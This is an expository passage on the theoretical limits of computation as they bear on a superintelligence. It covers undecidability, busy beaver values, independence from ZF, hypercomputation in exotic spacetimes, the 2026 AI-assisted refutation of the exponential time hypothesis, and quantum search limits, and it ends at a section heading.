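Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, extends the halting theorem to other questions about programs. It covers any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it has such a property. To see why, suppose that a program that never stops on any input lacks the property, and that some program Q has it. Someone who wanted to know whether a program P stops on an input x could write a new program that first runs P on x and then behaves like Q. The new program has the property if and only if P stops on x, so a test for the property would solve the halting problem. If a program that never stops has the property,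 the same argument works for the opposite property.

### What the theorems leave open

The halting theorem shows that no single algorithm can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. It doesn't show that the question is unanswerable for any particular program, and programmers regularly prove that particular programs stop.

The undecidability of the halting problem also depends on unlimited memory. A program with b bits of memory, including its place in its own code, can be in at most 2ᵇ different states. If it returns to an earlier state without any new input, it will repeat itself forever. A checker can therefore run it for 2ᵇ steps, and if the program is still going, it will never stop. *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (Borsten and Kim, 2026) notes that a computer with finite memory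 is strictly weaker than a Turing machine, however long it runs. This includes every physical computer of finite size and energy, because the Bekenstein bound limits how much information it can hold.

But the check quickly becomes impractical as memory grows. For a program with 399 bits of memory, it could take over 10¹²⁰ steps, more than Lloyd's estimate of the operations the observable universe could have performed so far. The halting problem for real computers is therefore decidable in principle but often intractable.

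An algorithm can also solve nearly all cases of a problem that no algorithm can solve completely. In 2006 Joel David Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov proved that a simple method settles the halting problem for almost all Turing machines whose tape ends on one side. The share it settles approaches 100% as the machines get larger. But the method works because the head of a random machine usually runs off the end of the tape before anything interesting happens, so it helps little with programs that people actually write. AIXI, the uncomputable ideal agent behind what Genewein and colleagues call universal AI, can also be approximated.

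### The busy beaver function

The busy beaver function gives an idea of how small a program can be and still resist every known method of determining whether it stops. The mathematician Tibor Radó introduced it in 1962 as a simple example of a function that no algorithm can compute. It concerns Turing machines that use only the symbols 0 and 1 and start on a tape full of zeros. At each step, the machine's current state and the symbol under its head determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. Some machines stop and some run forever. S(n) is the largest number of steps that any machine with n states takes before stopping.

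The record holder with two states, A and B, has four rules. In state A, if it reads 0, it writes 1, moves right and switches to B. If it reads 1, it moves left and switches to B. In state B, if it reads 0, it writes 1, moves left and switches to A. If it reads 1, it stops. Starting on a tape of all zeros, it writes four 1s and stops on its sixth step.

| States | Most steps before stopping |
|---|---|
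| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 21 |
| 4 | 107 |
| 5 | 47,176,870 |
| 6 | Unknown, but too large to write out in ordinary digits |

Let S(n) be the largest number of steps that any n-state Turing machine takes before halting, among those that halt when started on a blank tape. An algorithm that could compute S(n) for every n would solve the halting problem for these machines. It could run any n-state machine for S(n) steps, and a machine that was still running after that would never halt. Aaronson (2020) points out in *The Busy Beaver Frontier* that a computable upper bound on S(n) would also be enough. Since no algorithm can solve the halting problem, S(n) must eventually exceed every function that an algorithm can compute.

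Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the five-state record holder in 1989. Proving that no other five-state machine beats it required showing that each one either stops sooner or runs forever. Allen Brady, who had proved the fourth value, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the fifth. The bbchallenge collaboration proved it in 2024, and *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof. Most contributors had no academic post, and some are anonymous.

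There are nearly 17 trillion five-state machines. The collaboration reduced these to 181,385,789 by adding a rule to a machine only when its run required one, so machines that differed only in unused rules did not need separate checks. It then applied a series of "deciders", programs that each determine whether the machines in a large family halt.

Almost all of the deciders try to prove that a machine never stops by looking for a set of configurations that the machine can never leave. A configuration is the contents of the tape, the machine's state and the position of its head. The set must include the starting configuration and no configuration in which the machine stops.

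None of the deciders could settle the last thirteen machines, so each needed an individual proof. One of them behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it enters a loop. Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof, verified the entire argument. In July 2026, contributors finished translating the proof into Lean, mostly with the help of Claude, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), the collaboration's monthly bulletin.

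The sixth value, S(6), is vastly larger. In 2022 Pavel Kropitz showed that it exceeds 10↑↑15, which is a tower of fifteen tens (10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, and so on). According to Quanta Magazine (2025), nobody could write that number out even with a digit on every atom in the cosmos. The latest bound in BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* is from June 2025, when the anonymous contributor mxdys found a machine that runs for about 10↑↑(10↑↑(10↑↑8.1)) steps. The height of this tower is itself a tower, whose height is a third tower about eight tens high.

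To find S(6) exactly, researchers have to determine whether each six-state machine halts. BusyBeaverWiki, which counts equivalent machines as one, listed 608 as undecided on 30 October 2026, down from 1,326 ten months earlier. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) credits AI with much of the progress in September.

One of the hardest of these machines is Antihydra. In effect, it starts with the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down. It stops once it has produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, as they seem to, Antihydra almost certainly runs forever, but nobody has proved that it does. The problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about another simple rule for generating numbers.

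Somewhat larger machines can represent well-known mathematical problems. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state machine that checks the even numbers above 2 in turn and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It therefore stops only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. In September 2026 Joseph Shunia described a 120-state machine that stops only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. The November 2026 proof of the hypothesis, which Basu and Sabin reported, shows that this machine runs forever. The proof did not require a general method for solving the halting problem.

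### Machines beyond the standard axioms

Almost all of today's mathematics can be derived from the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms of set theory (ZF), usually together with the axiom of choice. One can build a Turing machine that generates every proof in ZF and stops if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, this machine runs forever, but ZF cannot prove that it does. Such a proof would establish ZF's own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

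If such a machine has n states, ZF cannot prove the value of S(n) either. Aaronson explains in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that if ZF could prove the value, it could also prove that the machine runs for more than S(n) steps, and therefore forever.

In 2016, Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson built the first explicit machine whose behaviour cannot be determined in ZF. It had 7,910 states. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the smallest known machine of this kind had 432 states by August 2025. The record then fell four times between 11 and 21 October 2026, to 215 states. ChatGPT helped to find some of the smaller machines, and Claude helped to write computer-checked proofs about them. All these results still hold when the axiom of choice is added to ZF.

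ZF stops being able to determine busy beaver values at some number of states between 6 and 215. Aaronson once conjectured that this happens by 20 states. After the 2025 result on six-state machines, he suggested that it might happen as early as seven, eight or nine.

A superintelligence could settle whether the 215-state machine halts by adding the axiom that ZF is consistent. The stronger system would still fail on other machines, and it could not prove its own consistency. Even a superintelligence would therefore have to trust some axioms without a proof that they are consistent. Human mathematicians already do this because their axioms seem right and have never led to a contradiction.

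### Undecidable questions in physics

A physical system can carry out a computation, so answering a question about its behaviour can require solving the halting problem. The best-known example is the spectral gap, the energy that a quantum system needs to move from its lowest energy level to the next. Materials with a gap behave very differently at low temperatures from those without one. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can decide, for every description of the forces between neighbouring particles, whether the material has a gap.

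"Undecidability of the Spectral Gap" describes particles on a flat square grid, each of which interacts only with its neighbours. The interactions are chosen so that the lowest-energy arrangement records a Turing machine's run. Whether the machine ever stops affects the energy, and the energy determines whether the material has a spectral gap. A general method for detecting spectral gaps would therefore solve the halting problem.

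The theorem applies only to infinite grids. For a finite grid, a computer can calculate the energy levels to any desired precision, although this may take far too long. The undecidable question is whether the gap shrinks towards zero as the grid grows without end. A small grid has room for only the early part of the Turing machine's run, so a machine that stops after a trillion steps can look exactly like one that never stops. No formula can give a grid size that is always large enough to tell the two apart, because such a formula would also give an upper bound on the busy beaver function.

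A real piece of material has a finite number of particles, so its energy levels are calculable in principle. But the theorem means physicists can't always safely extrapolate from small samples to large ones. Each particle in the original proof needed an enormous number of possible states, so it is unclear how often this problem arises in ordinary materials.

### Whether a theory of everything could be algorithmic

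Faizal, Krauss and colleagues argue in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) that no purely algorithmic theory could describe all of physics, and that the universe therefore cannot be a computer simulation.

Faizal and colleagues treat a future theory of quantum gravity as a formal system, with a finite list of axioms and mechanical rules for drawing conclusions from them. The system has to be consistent and able to express arithmetic, so Gödel's theorems apply and some true statements have no proof in it. They claim that these statements correspond to real physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole. To include those facts, they add a "truth predicate", which identifies true statements without an algorithm. They conclude that a simulation would leave those facts out, because it can run only algorithms. They cite the spectral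 gap and similar results as evidence that physics contains undecidable facts.

Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that they have confused proving things about a process with running it. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Patterns in the game can act as a Turing machine, so no algorithm can decide for every pattern whether it will settle down. A laptop can still run the game, because it only has to apply the rule to get the next step. A commenter in the forum thread *Universe can't be a simulation?* (2025) raised the same objection.

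This reply is convincing. Undecidability would prevent a simulation only if some physical process had to solve an undecidable problem to get from one moment to the next, and nobody has found such a process. The spectral gap theorem provides no example, since a real material's behavior doesn't require settling whether an infinite version of it would have a gap. *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything* (Khan, 2026) defends the proposal and suggests that non-algorithmic understanding is part of nature, but does not identify such a process either.

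The link between Gödel's theorems and black holes is also weak. The unprovable statements that Gödel constructed are about whole numbers, and Faizal and colleagues assert the connection with microscopic states without deriving it. They also misstate a theorem by Gregory Chaitin, claiming that a formal system cannot decide any sufficiently complex statement. Chaitin's theorem is narrower. It says that each formal system has a complexity threshold, and that the system cannot prove that any particular string of digits exceeds it. Many very complex statements are easy to prove, such as the statement that a particular random number with a billion digits equals itself.

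The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, quoted on the blog Skeptophilia, similarly complains that the paper "assumes its major premise". *Spacetime singularities and incompleteness* (2026) adds that a statement that cannot be proved in one theory can always be proved in some other theory, so Gödel's result does not prevent physicists from finding axioms for a particular physical theory.

Even with a final theory of physics, a superintelligence might be unable to work out some of the theory's consequences, just as knowing all the rules of the Game of Life is not enough to determine the fate of every pattern. *Gödel's undecidability theorems and the search for a theory of everything* (Kiefer, 2023) argues that, unless spacetime is made of discrete units, nobody can ever decide whether a given theory is the final one. If so, a superintelligence might find the correct theory without being able to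 establish that no more fundamental theory exists.

### The Lucas–Penrose argument

The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that human minds are not bound by the limits in these theorems, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. They suppose that some formal system F captures everything a human mathematician can prove. Gödel's method produces a statement G, which in effect means that F cannot prove G. If F is consistent, it cannot prove G, so G is true. The mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G is true, and therefore knows something F cannot prove, which contradicts the assumption about F. The same reasoning applies to any F, so Lucas and Penrose conclude that no algorithm can match the human mind.

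The standard reply is that the mathematician has shown only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. A system that captured all of someone's mathematical ability would be enormously complicated, and that person might not recognise it, let alone be able to prove that it is consistent. People also make mistakes and sometimes hold contradictory beliefs, so a system that described their reasoning accurately might well be inconsistent.

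The philosopher C. H. Whiteley pointed out in 1962 that humans have similar blind spots. Lucas would contradict himself by asserting the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", while everyone else can see that it is true. Few people would conclude from this that Lucas's mind is inherently more limited than everyone else's.

Most logicians and philosophers reject the Lucas–Penrose argument for reasons like these. Even if it were sound, it would not clearly limit AI. Penrose attributes the mind's extra ability to a physical process in the brain, and engineers could in principle build that process into a machine. The machine would not be running only an algorithm, but it could still be a superintelligence.

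### Computing in unusual spacetimes

Quantum computers cannot solve the halting problem either. They may solve some problems much faster than ordinary computers, but a Turing machine with enough time can compute anything they can.

One way to go beyond Turing machines would be to complete infinitely many steps in a finite time. A computer that took half a second for its first step, a quarter for its second, an eighth for its third and so on would finish them all within one second. No known machine can keep speeding up like this, but general relativity seems to allow a substitute, because time can pass at different rates for different travellers.

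In a Malament–Hogarth spacetime, a computer can run for an infinite time while only a finite time passes for an observer who can receive every signal it sends. To test whether a program ever stops, the computer runs it and sends a signal if it stops. If the observer reaches the point by which any signal would have arrived and has received none, the program runs forever. Einstein's equations allow such spacetimes, including idealised rotating black holes.

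Borsten and Kim argue that quantum effects spoil these schemes. They begin with ordinary flat spacetime, where an observer can gain time by accelerating away from a computer and coming back, as in the twin paradox. To an accelerating observer, empty space appears to contain warm radiation, and its temperature rises with the acceleration. If the observer can survive temperatures up to T, and α is the computer's elapsed time divided by the observer's time τ, then in everyday units

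ln α ≤ πkTτ/ħ.

This limit is very high. At 300 K, the logarithm could grow by more than 10¹⁴ for each second the observer experiences, although this would need an acceleration of about 7 × 10²² metres per second squared. But the ratio is always finite, so the observer could never see the end of an infinite computation.

Anti-de Sitter space, a hypothetical universe whose empty space has negative energy, appears to allow a computer to run for an infinite time while an observer waits for a finite time. The computer does this by travelling towards the edge of space, but it is exposed to radiation at a constant temperature. Most of the radiation's particles are harmless, but over an infinite time, one energetic enough to destroy the computer is almost certain to arrive.

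With a rotating black hole, the computer stays outside while the observer falls towards a second horizon inside the first. On the way, the observer receives signals from the whole infinite future of the outside world. This requires a black hole that lasts forever, but real ones slowly evaporate. Surrounding the hole with warm radiation could prevent that, but the radiation would eventually destroy the computer. Borsten and Kim also expect the inner horizon to burn up anyone who tries to cross it, which would prevent the observer from repeating the process with one black hole after another.

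This argument against computing beyond Turing machines depends partly on conjectures about quantum gravity, so it does not prove that such computing is impossible. It also excludes observers made purely of information, who could travel as a beam of light and experience no time. That exception matters for a superintelligence, which could also switch itself off while another machine worked. However long it stayed off, the other machine would have completed only a finite number of steps by the time the superintelligence woke up.

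Memory is another obstacle. A program that runs forever may need more and more of it, and a computer with finite memory would eventually run out, even if it had infinite time. To solve the halting problem in full, the computer would need an endless supply of matter as well as an unusual spacetime.

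## Problems that are solvable but take too long

An algorithm that always gives the right answer can still be useless if it takes too many steps. Complexity theory studies how many steps problems need, so it matters to a superintelligence even when every question it faces is decidable. A faster machine spends less time on each step but doesn't reduce the number of steps.

### How the number of steps grows

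Suppose a traveller wants a round trip that visits each of n towns exactly once, using only existing roads. The simplest way to find out whether such a trip exists is to try the towns in every order, which takes about n! steps (1 × 2 × 3 × … × n). Pilipczuk (2017), in *ETH and SETH lower bounds*, compares this with a method that takes about 2ⁿ steps and the fastest algorithm known at the time, at about 1.657ⁿ. The table adds n⁴ for contrast.

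| n | n⁴ | 1.657ⁿ | 2ⁿ | n! |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 160,000 | 24,000 | 1 million | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| 100 | 100 million | 8.6 × 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 9.3 × 10¹⁵⁷ |
| 400 | 26 billion | 5.4 × 10⁸⁷ | 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ | 6.4 × 10⁸⁶⁸ |

With a thousand times the computing power, an n⁴ algorithm could handle inputs more than five times as large, but a 2ⁿ algorithm could handle only ten more towns.

In 1965, Jack Edmonds published an n⁴ algorithm for a different problem, pairing up as many points of a network as possible, and wanted a word for what made it better than listing every pairing. According to Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, he chose "good", which later researchers took to mean polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. "Quickly" also means polynomial time in the definitions of P (problems a computer can solve quickly) and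 NP (problems whose proposed solutions it can check quickly).

Polynomial time is only a rough guide to what is practical. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time but needs about 10³⁰¹ steps on an input of size two. Edmonds warned against letting any rigid criterion hold up the development of practical algorithms.

### 3-SAT and NP-completeness

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition has a form such as "A or B or not C". Checking a proposed assignment takes one pass through the list, so 3-SAT is in NP. Trying every assignment takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. A formula with 400 variables might fit in a short booklet, but it has about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ possible assignments, slightly more than the number of operations that the observable universe could have performed so far, by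 Lloyd's estimate.

The problem becomes easy if each condition joins only two variables. That version, 2-SAT, is in P (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). If the formula contains "A or B" and A is false, B has to be true, so a program can follow chains of forced values. With three variables in each condition, setting one to false still leaves a choice between the other two, and the choices multiply.

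3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. This is because a formula can describe the run of any program that checks proposed solutions. The formula has one variable for each bit of the program's memory at each step, and short conditions make each bit follow correctly from a few bits at the step before. A final condition requires the program to answer "yes", so the formula can be satisfied exactly when some proposed solution would pass the check. Thousands of other problems are NP-complete, including the traveller's round trip.

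Researchers have found much better algorithms for 3-SAT than trying every assignment. Cook mentions one from 1985 that takes about 1.618ⁿ steps, and Kovacs-Deak (2021), in *Algorithmic Lower Bounds*, lists a later one that takes about 1.33ⁿ and a randomized one that takes about 1.308ⁿ. For 400 variables, the randomized algorithm takes about 4 × 10⁴⁶ steps, ignoring some smaller factors. A room-temperature machine that used the Sun's whole output and erased a thousand bits at each step could finish in about six minutes. So the figure of 2⁴⁰⁰ rules out only the method of trying every assignment. The randomized algorithm doesn't reach 10¹²⁰ steps until there are about 1,030 variables.

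### Worst cases and typical cases

Engineers routinely solve satisfiability problems with hundreds of thousands of variables, and sometimes millions, on ordinary computers. Many of these problems come from checking chip designs. The variables stand for signals in the circuit, and a satisfying assignment would describe a case where the chip gives a wrong result.

Most programs that solve these formulas use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). The solver guesses the value of one variable and works out which other values the guess forces. If this leads to a contradiction, the solver traces which guesses caused it, adds a condition that forbids that combination, and backtracks. A condition that mentions ten variables excludes one in every 1,024 assignments, which is 2³⁹⁰ assignments in a formula with 400 variables.

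Solvers work well on formulas that describe chips because these formulas have a lot of structure. A few input signals determine most of the others, and each part of a circuit connects to the rest through a limited number of wires. But researchers can't fully explain why solvers do so well, and they can't reliably predict from a formula's size how long it will take to solve.

A random formula with several hundred variables can be harder to solve than an industrial one with a million. The hardest random formulas tend to have about 4.26 conditions per variable. With far fewer conditions almost every formula has a solution, and with far more almost none does, so it takes less work to find out whether a given formula has one.

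Whether a formula is hard can also depend on the method used to solve it. One well-known family of formulas states that n + 1 pigeons can sit in n holes with no two sharing a hole, which is impossible because there are more pigeons than holes. A solver that can count reaches this conclusion quickly, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the reasoning that basic CDCL solvers use needs exponentially many steps to reach it.

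A worst-case bound is therefore weak evidence about any particular task. Even if the general problem of designing molecules or scheduling factories is NP-complete, anyone who argues that a superintelligence could not solve a particular case would still have to show that the case is one of the hard ones and that an approximate answer would not be good enough.

### What is proved and what is only believed

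Some problems provably need a great many steps. The 1965 proof of the time hierarchy theorem uses the same trick as the proof of the halting theorem, but with a limit on the number of steps. A program D reads the text of a program P, of length n, and runs P on that text for up to n² steps. If P has answered by then, D gives the opposite answer. D needs a little more than n² steps, and n³ is ample when the text is long. Adding unused lines makes any short program long enough. No program that always finishes within n² steps can give the same answers as D, because the two give opposite answers when the input is that program's own text. So some problems are solvable in n³ steps but not in n². By a similar argument, some problems solvable in exponential time have no polynomial-time algorithm.

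Chess is a natural example. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein studied chess on an n by n board, without the rule that ends a game after many moves with no progress. They showed how to turn any problem solvable in exponential time into a chess position on a large enough board. Deciding who wins from an arbitrary position therefore takes exponential time in the worst case, whatever algorithm the player uses.

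The theorem doesn't apply to ordinary chess, because an eight-by-eight board has a finite number of positions, about 5 × 10⁴⁴. A large enough computer could work backwards from every checkmate and record the result of each position. If it stored one bit per atomic nucleus, the density Lloyd considers for ordinary matter, the record would have a mass of roughly 10²⁰ kilograms, about a tenth that of the dwarf planet Ceres.

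Nobody has a comparable proof for 3-SAT or any other NP-complete problem. Every problem in NP can be solved in exponential time by trying every possible solution, and the hierarchy theorem shows that some problems solvable in exponential time can't be solved in polynomial time. NP lies between these two classes and might equal P. The main evidence against this is that researchers have searched for half a century without finding a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem.

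### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Even if P and NP differ, an NP-complete problem might need only slightly more than polynomial time. Pilipczuk's example is the round trip through n towns. P ≠ NP would rule out a polynomial-time algorithm for it, but would not settle whether the 1.657ⁿ steps could be reduced to something like 2^√n, which is about a million for 400 towns. Researchers wanted an assumption strong enough to answer such questions.

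The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) was that assumption. Algorithms for 3-SAT had brought the base of the exponential down from 2 to about 1.308, and the hypothesis was that it could never come arbitrarily close to 1. Researchers also used a stronger version about k-SAT, in which each condition may join up to k variables. The best k-SAT algorithms listed in Williams's *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* take about 2^(n − n/k) steps, so their advantage over trying every assignment shrinks as k grows. The strong hypothesis was that no algorithm could avoid this shrinking advantage.

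The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) implies a limit on how fast one can find k people who all know one another among n people. Checking every group of k takes about nᵏ steps, and Lance Fortnow explains on the blog Computational Complexity that this is essentially the best possible if ETH is true.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had refuted both versions. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), the company had asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead the work of understanding, checking and publishing the proof. Williams brought in Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis. OpenAI did not pay them or ask them to sign confidentiality agreements. Impagliazzo called the first version of the proof completely unreadable, so the team prepared a clearer one before publication.

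Anthropic's model had reached the result independently, as Самойлова (2026), in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени*, reports. For every fixed k, both companies' algorithms solve k-SAT in

2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

steps, apart from a polynomial factor. The O stands for an unspecified constant multiplier. Since the exponent is a shrinking fraction of n, the base of the exponential has no floor above 1.

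OpenAI also published a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon wrote simpler proofs, which give up some speed for clarity. Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass wrote the 18-page elementary proof that followed in November. Cook quotes them as saying that the main ideas were their own, but that ChatGPT was invaluable for exploring definitions and approaches.

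### How the refutation works

OpenAI's algorithm counts all the satisfying assignments, which also shows whether there are any. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains the main idea without advanced mathematics. For a given assignment, each condition scores 1 if it is satisfied and 0 if not. The product of these scores is 1 if the assignment satisfies every condition and 0 otherwise, so adding up the products over all assignments gives the count.

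Counting a formula's solutions is much easier if the formula splits. Suppose 100 variables form two groups of 50 and no condition involves variables from both. A program can then count the solutions for each group separately and multiply the two counts, which takes 2 × 2⁵⁰ attempts instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Hard formulas usually don't split this way, because many conditions connect the groups no matter how the variables are divided.

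The algorithm avoids this by altering the formula. Inside some conditions, it replaces a variable with a mixture of variables that depends on a number T. When T is 0, the mixture is the original variable. At certain other values of T, most of the connections between groups disappear and the formula nearly splits. The sum is no longer a true count at those values, but it is a polynomial in T, so enough information about it at some points determines its value everywhere. The algorithm calculates the sum where the formula nearly splits and uses the results to work out the value at T = 0.

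Dias and Lima give an example with three variables and two conditions, "A or B" and "B or C". Five of the eight assignments satisfy both. The conditions share B, so the formula does not split into independent parts. Replacing B in the second condition with (1 − T)B + TC changes the sum that counts solutions to 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second condition is "C or C", so the formula splits into "A or B", with three solutions, and C, with one, which gives a product of 3. A line with slope −2 and value 3 at T = 1 has value 5 at T = 0, which is the correct count.

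Three parts of this procedure take time on a large formula. The program has to count the solutions within each group, which takes longer for larger groups. To handle the connections that remain, it computes a few summaries of each group, such as how many of its variables are true, and goes through every combination of their values. Finally, it has to compute slopes and higher rates of change, which is slow because the formula splits at the chosen value of T but not on either side of it. Reducing the time for one part tends to increase the time for another. Most of the difficulty in the proof is keeping all three times well below 2ⁿ.

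An appendix to OpenAI's paper reaches the final running time by a different route, using tensor networks and a theorem set out in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (2026). A Boolean tensor network is a set of points joined by lines, with one bit on each line and a table at each point that assigns a number to every combination of bits on its lines. Contracting the network means multiplying the numbers from all the tables for each choice of bits, then adding up the products. A network can represent a 3-SAT formula so that this sum is the number of solutions. Trying every choice for σ lines takes 2^σ steps. The theorem reduces this to 2^O(σ/√(log σ)) if no point has too many lines.

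Anthropic's algorithm also contracts a network, in this case one with every point joined to every other. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes how the algorithm rewrites the sum as a combination of simpler sums, some added and some subtracted, merges groups of points, and repeats the process on the result. Each extra level squares the number of points K that the method can handle, which doubles log K, and divides the exponent per bit by about √2. The exponent per bit therefore falls in proportion to 1/√(log K), which is why the running time contains the square root of a logarithm.

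### What the refutation changed

The new algorithms do not speed up any calculation that a physical computer could carry out. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the settings in OpenAI's paper to calculate how large a formula must be before OpenAI's algorithm does anything other than try every assignment. The version in the appendix does so only for formulas with at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (conditions), a number with 39,457 digits. The version in the main text needs more than 2^(10¹⁰) variables. The observable universe could store perhaps 10¹²⁰ bits, or about 2³⁹⁹, which is too few to hold even the smallest of these formulas.

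Computer scientists call such methods galactic algorithms. Recht sees them as a sign that complexity theory has moved away from the practical problems it began with. That criticism is fair when the goal is to run programs. But ETH was a claim about all possible algorithms, so one impractical algorithm is enough to disprove it.

Later work might make the method practical. Majdoddin calculates that, for formulas with one clause per variable, Anthropic's algorithm originally became faster than the best earlier ones at about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses, and lowers this to about 2⁴²⁰, which is still more clauses than the universe has bits. For general 3-SAT formulas, Majdoddin proves, within a simplified model of the running time, that no algorithm built on the same grid pattern can be faster than the earlier ones below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, so a practical algorithm would need a new idea as well as better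 constants.

Most of the limits derived from ETH need only small changes. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) suggest returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. They prove it equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1 − ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero, which rules out an exponent of n^0.99, for example. The exponent in the new algorithms eventually exceeds n^0.99, so the older hypothesis could still be true. Anyone who relied on ETH to rule out an algorithm can usually use the weaker hypothesis to rule out a slightly faster one.

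A few problems gain asymptotically faster algorithms. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives two examples: vertex cover (finding a small set of points that touches every line in a network) and independent set (finding a large set of points with no lines between them). Both translate into 3-SAT without too many extra variables. If the chosen points must also form a connected piece, the natural translation uses about n log n variables, and the new algorithms' gain of roughly √(log n) is too small to offset the extra factor of log n.

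The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip, also gains too many variables when translated into 3-SAT, so the best algorithm for it still takes about 2ⁿ steps. Fortnow notes that subexponential algorithms for every problem in NP would require an exponent for 3-SAT that grows more slowly than every fixed power of n, even n^0.01, and the new exponent is almost n. The refutation therefore has little bearing on P versus NP, which is still open.

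Conversely, an algorithm whose running time grows exponentially can still be practical. Even before it was refuted, ETH allowed for an algorithm that takes 2^(n/1000) steps, which would solve any 3-SAT formula with 40,000 variables in about a trillion steps, an easy task for a modern computer. The refutation of ETH weakens the case for other conjectured limits, but it doesn't give a superintelligence anything extra to compute with.

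### What quantum computers add

A quantum computer can hold a combination of all 2ⁿ assignments and evaluate a formula on all of them in a single run. But measuring the result reveals only one assignment, chosen at random, so a quantum algorithm has to make the right assignment more likely before the measurement.

Lov Grover found a general quantum search algorithm in 1996. Each of N possibilities has an amplitude, a number whose square is the probability of observing it. At the start, every amplitude is 1/√N. Each round of the algorithm reverses the sign of the solution's amplitude and then reflects all the amplitudes about their average, which at first raises the solution's amplitude by about 2/√N. After about 0.8√N rounds, a measurement almost certainly finds the solution. An ordinary search would need about N/2 attempts on average.

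For 400 variables, Grover's algorithm reduces 2⁴⁰⁰ attempts to about 2²⁰⁰, or 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. This is still slower than the classical algorithm that takes 1.308ⁿ steps, because Grover's takes about 1.414ⁿ. Using Grover's method on the random choices in that classical algorithm reduces the total to roughly 1.144ⁿ, or about 2 × 10²³ for 400 variables. Dividing a Grover search among a million quantum computers makes it only a thousand times faster.

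A quantum algorithm that can only test possibilities cannot improve on the square root. Suppose it makes T tests when there is no solution. Each test spreads a total probability of 1 over the N possibilities, so some possibility receives a total of at most T/N over the whole run. Turning that possibility into a solution changes the final quantum state by at most about 2T/√N. The algorithm can detect this change only if it is reasonably large, so T must be at least some fixed fraction of √N.

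This proof treats the test as a black box, but a quantum algorithm that uses the structure of a problem can be much faster. Shor's algorithm, from 1994, finds the prime factors of large numbers in polynomial time by exploiting a repeating pattern, while the best published classical methods take far longer. Factoring probably isn't NP-complete, though, and nobody has found a similar pattern in 3-SAT.

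In November 2026, an AI system proved a conjecture that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009 about how much structure a large quantum speed-up needs. It concerns polynomials of degree d in n variables, where each variable is 0 or 1 and the polynomial's values lie between 0 and 1. If the value of such a polynomial varies by a reasonable amount, then some variable has an influence of at least 1 divided by a polynomial in d (Aaronson 2026, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*).

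The theorem applies to quantum algorithms because when one reads its input T times, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the input bits. Some bit therefore has a noticeable influence on the answer. A classical algorithm can read that bit, then find the most influential bit among the rest, and continue until the answer is nearly settled. So for a yes-or-no question about random bits, a quantum computer cannot use exponentially fewer readings than a classical one on most inputs. This limit doesn't apply to Shor's algorithm, which works on inputs with a hidden repeating pattern, because such inputs are extremely rare among all possible inputs. Aaronson adds that most experts never expected the excluded speed-ups to exist, and that the theorem doesn't affect how engineers build quantum computers.

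Quantum computers would help a superintelligence greatly with some structured problems but only to a limited extent with searches. Doubling the length of a cipher's secret key cancels the advantage that Grover's algorithm gives an attacker. Finding a 256-bit key by brute force takes up to 2²⁵⁶ attempts on an ordinary computer and about 2¹²⁸, or 3 × 10³⁸, on a quantum one.

### How much still depends on P = NP

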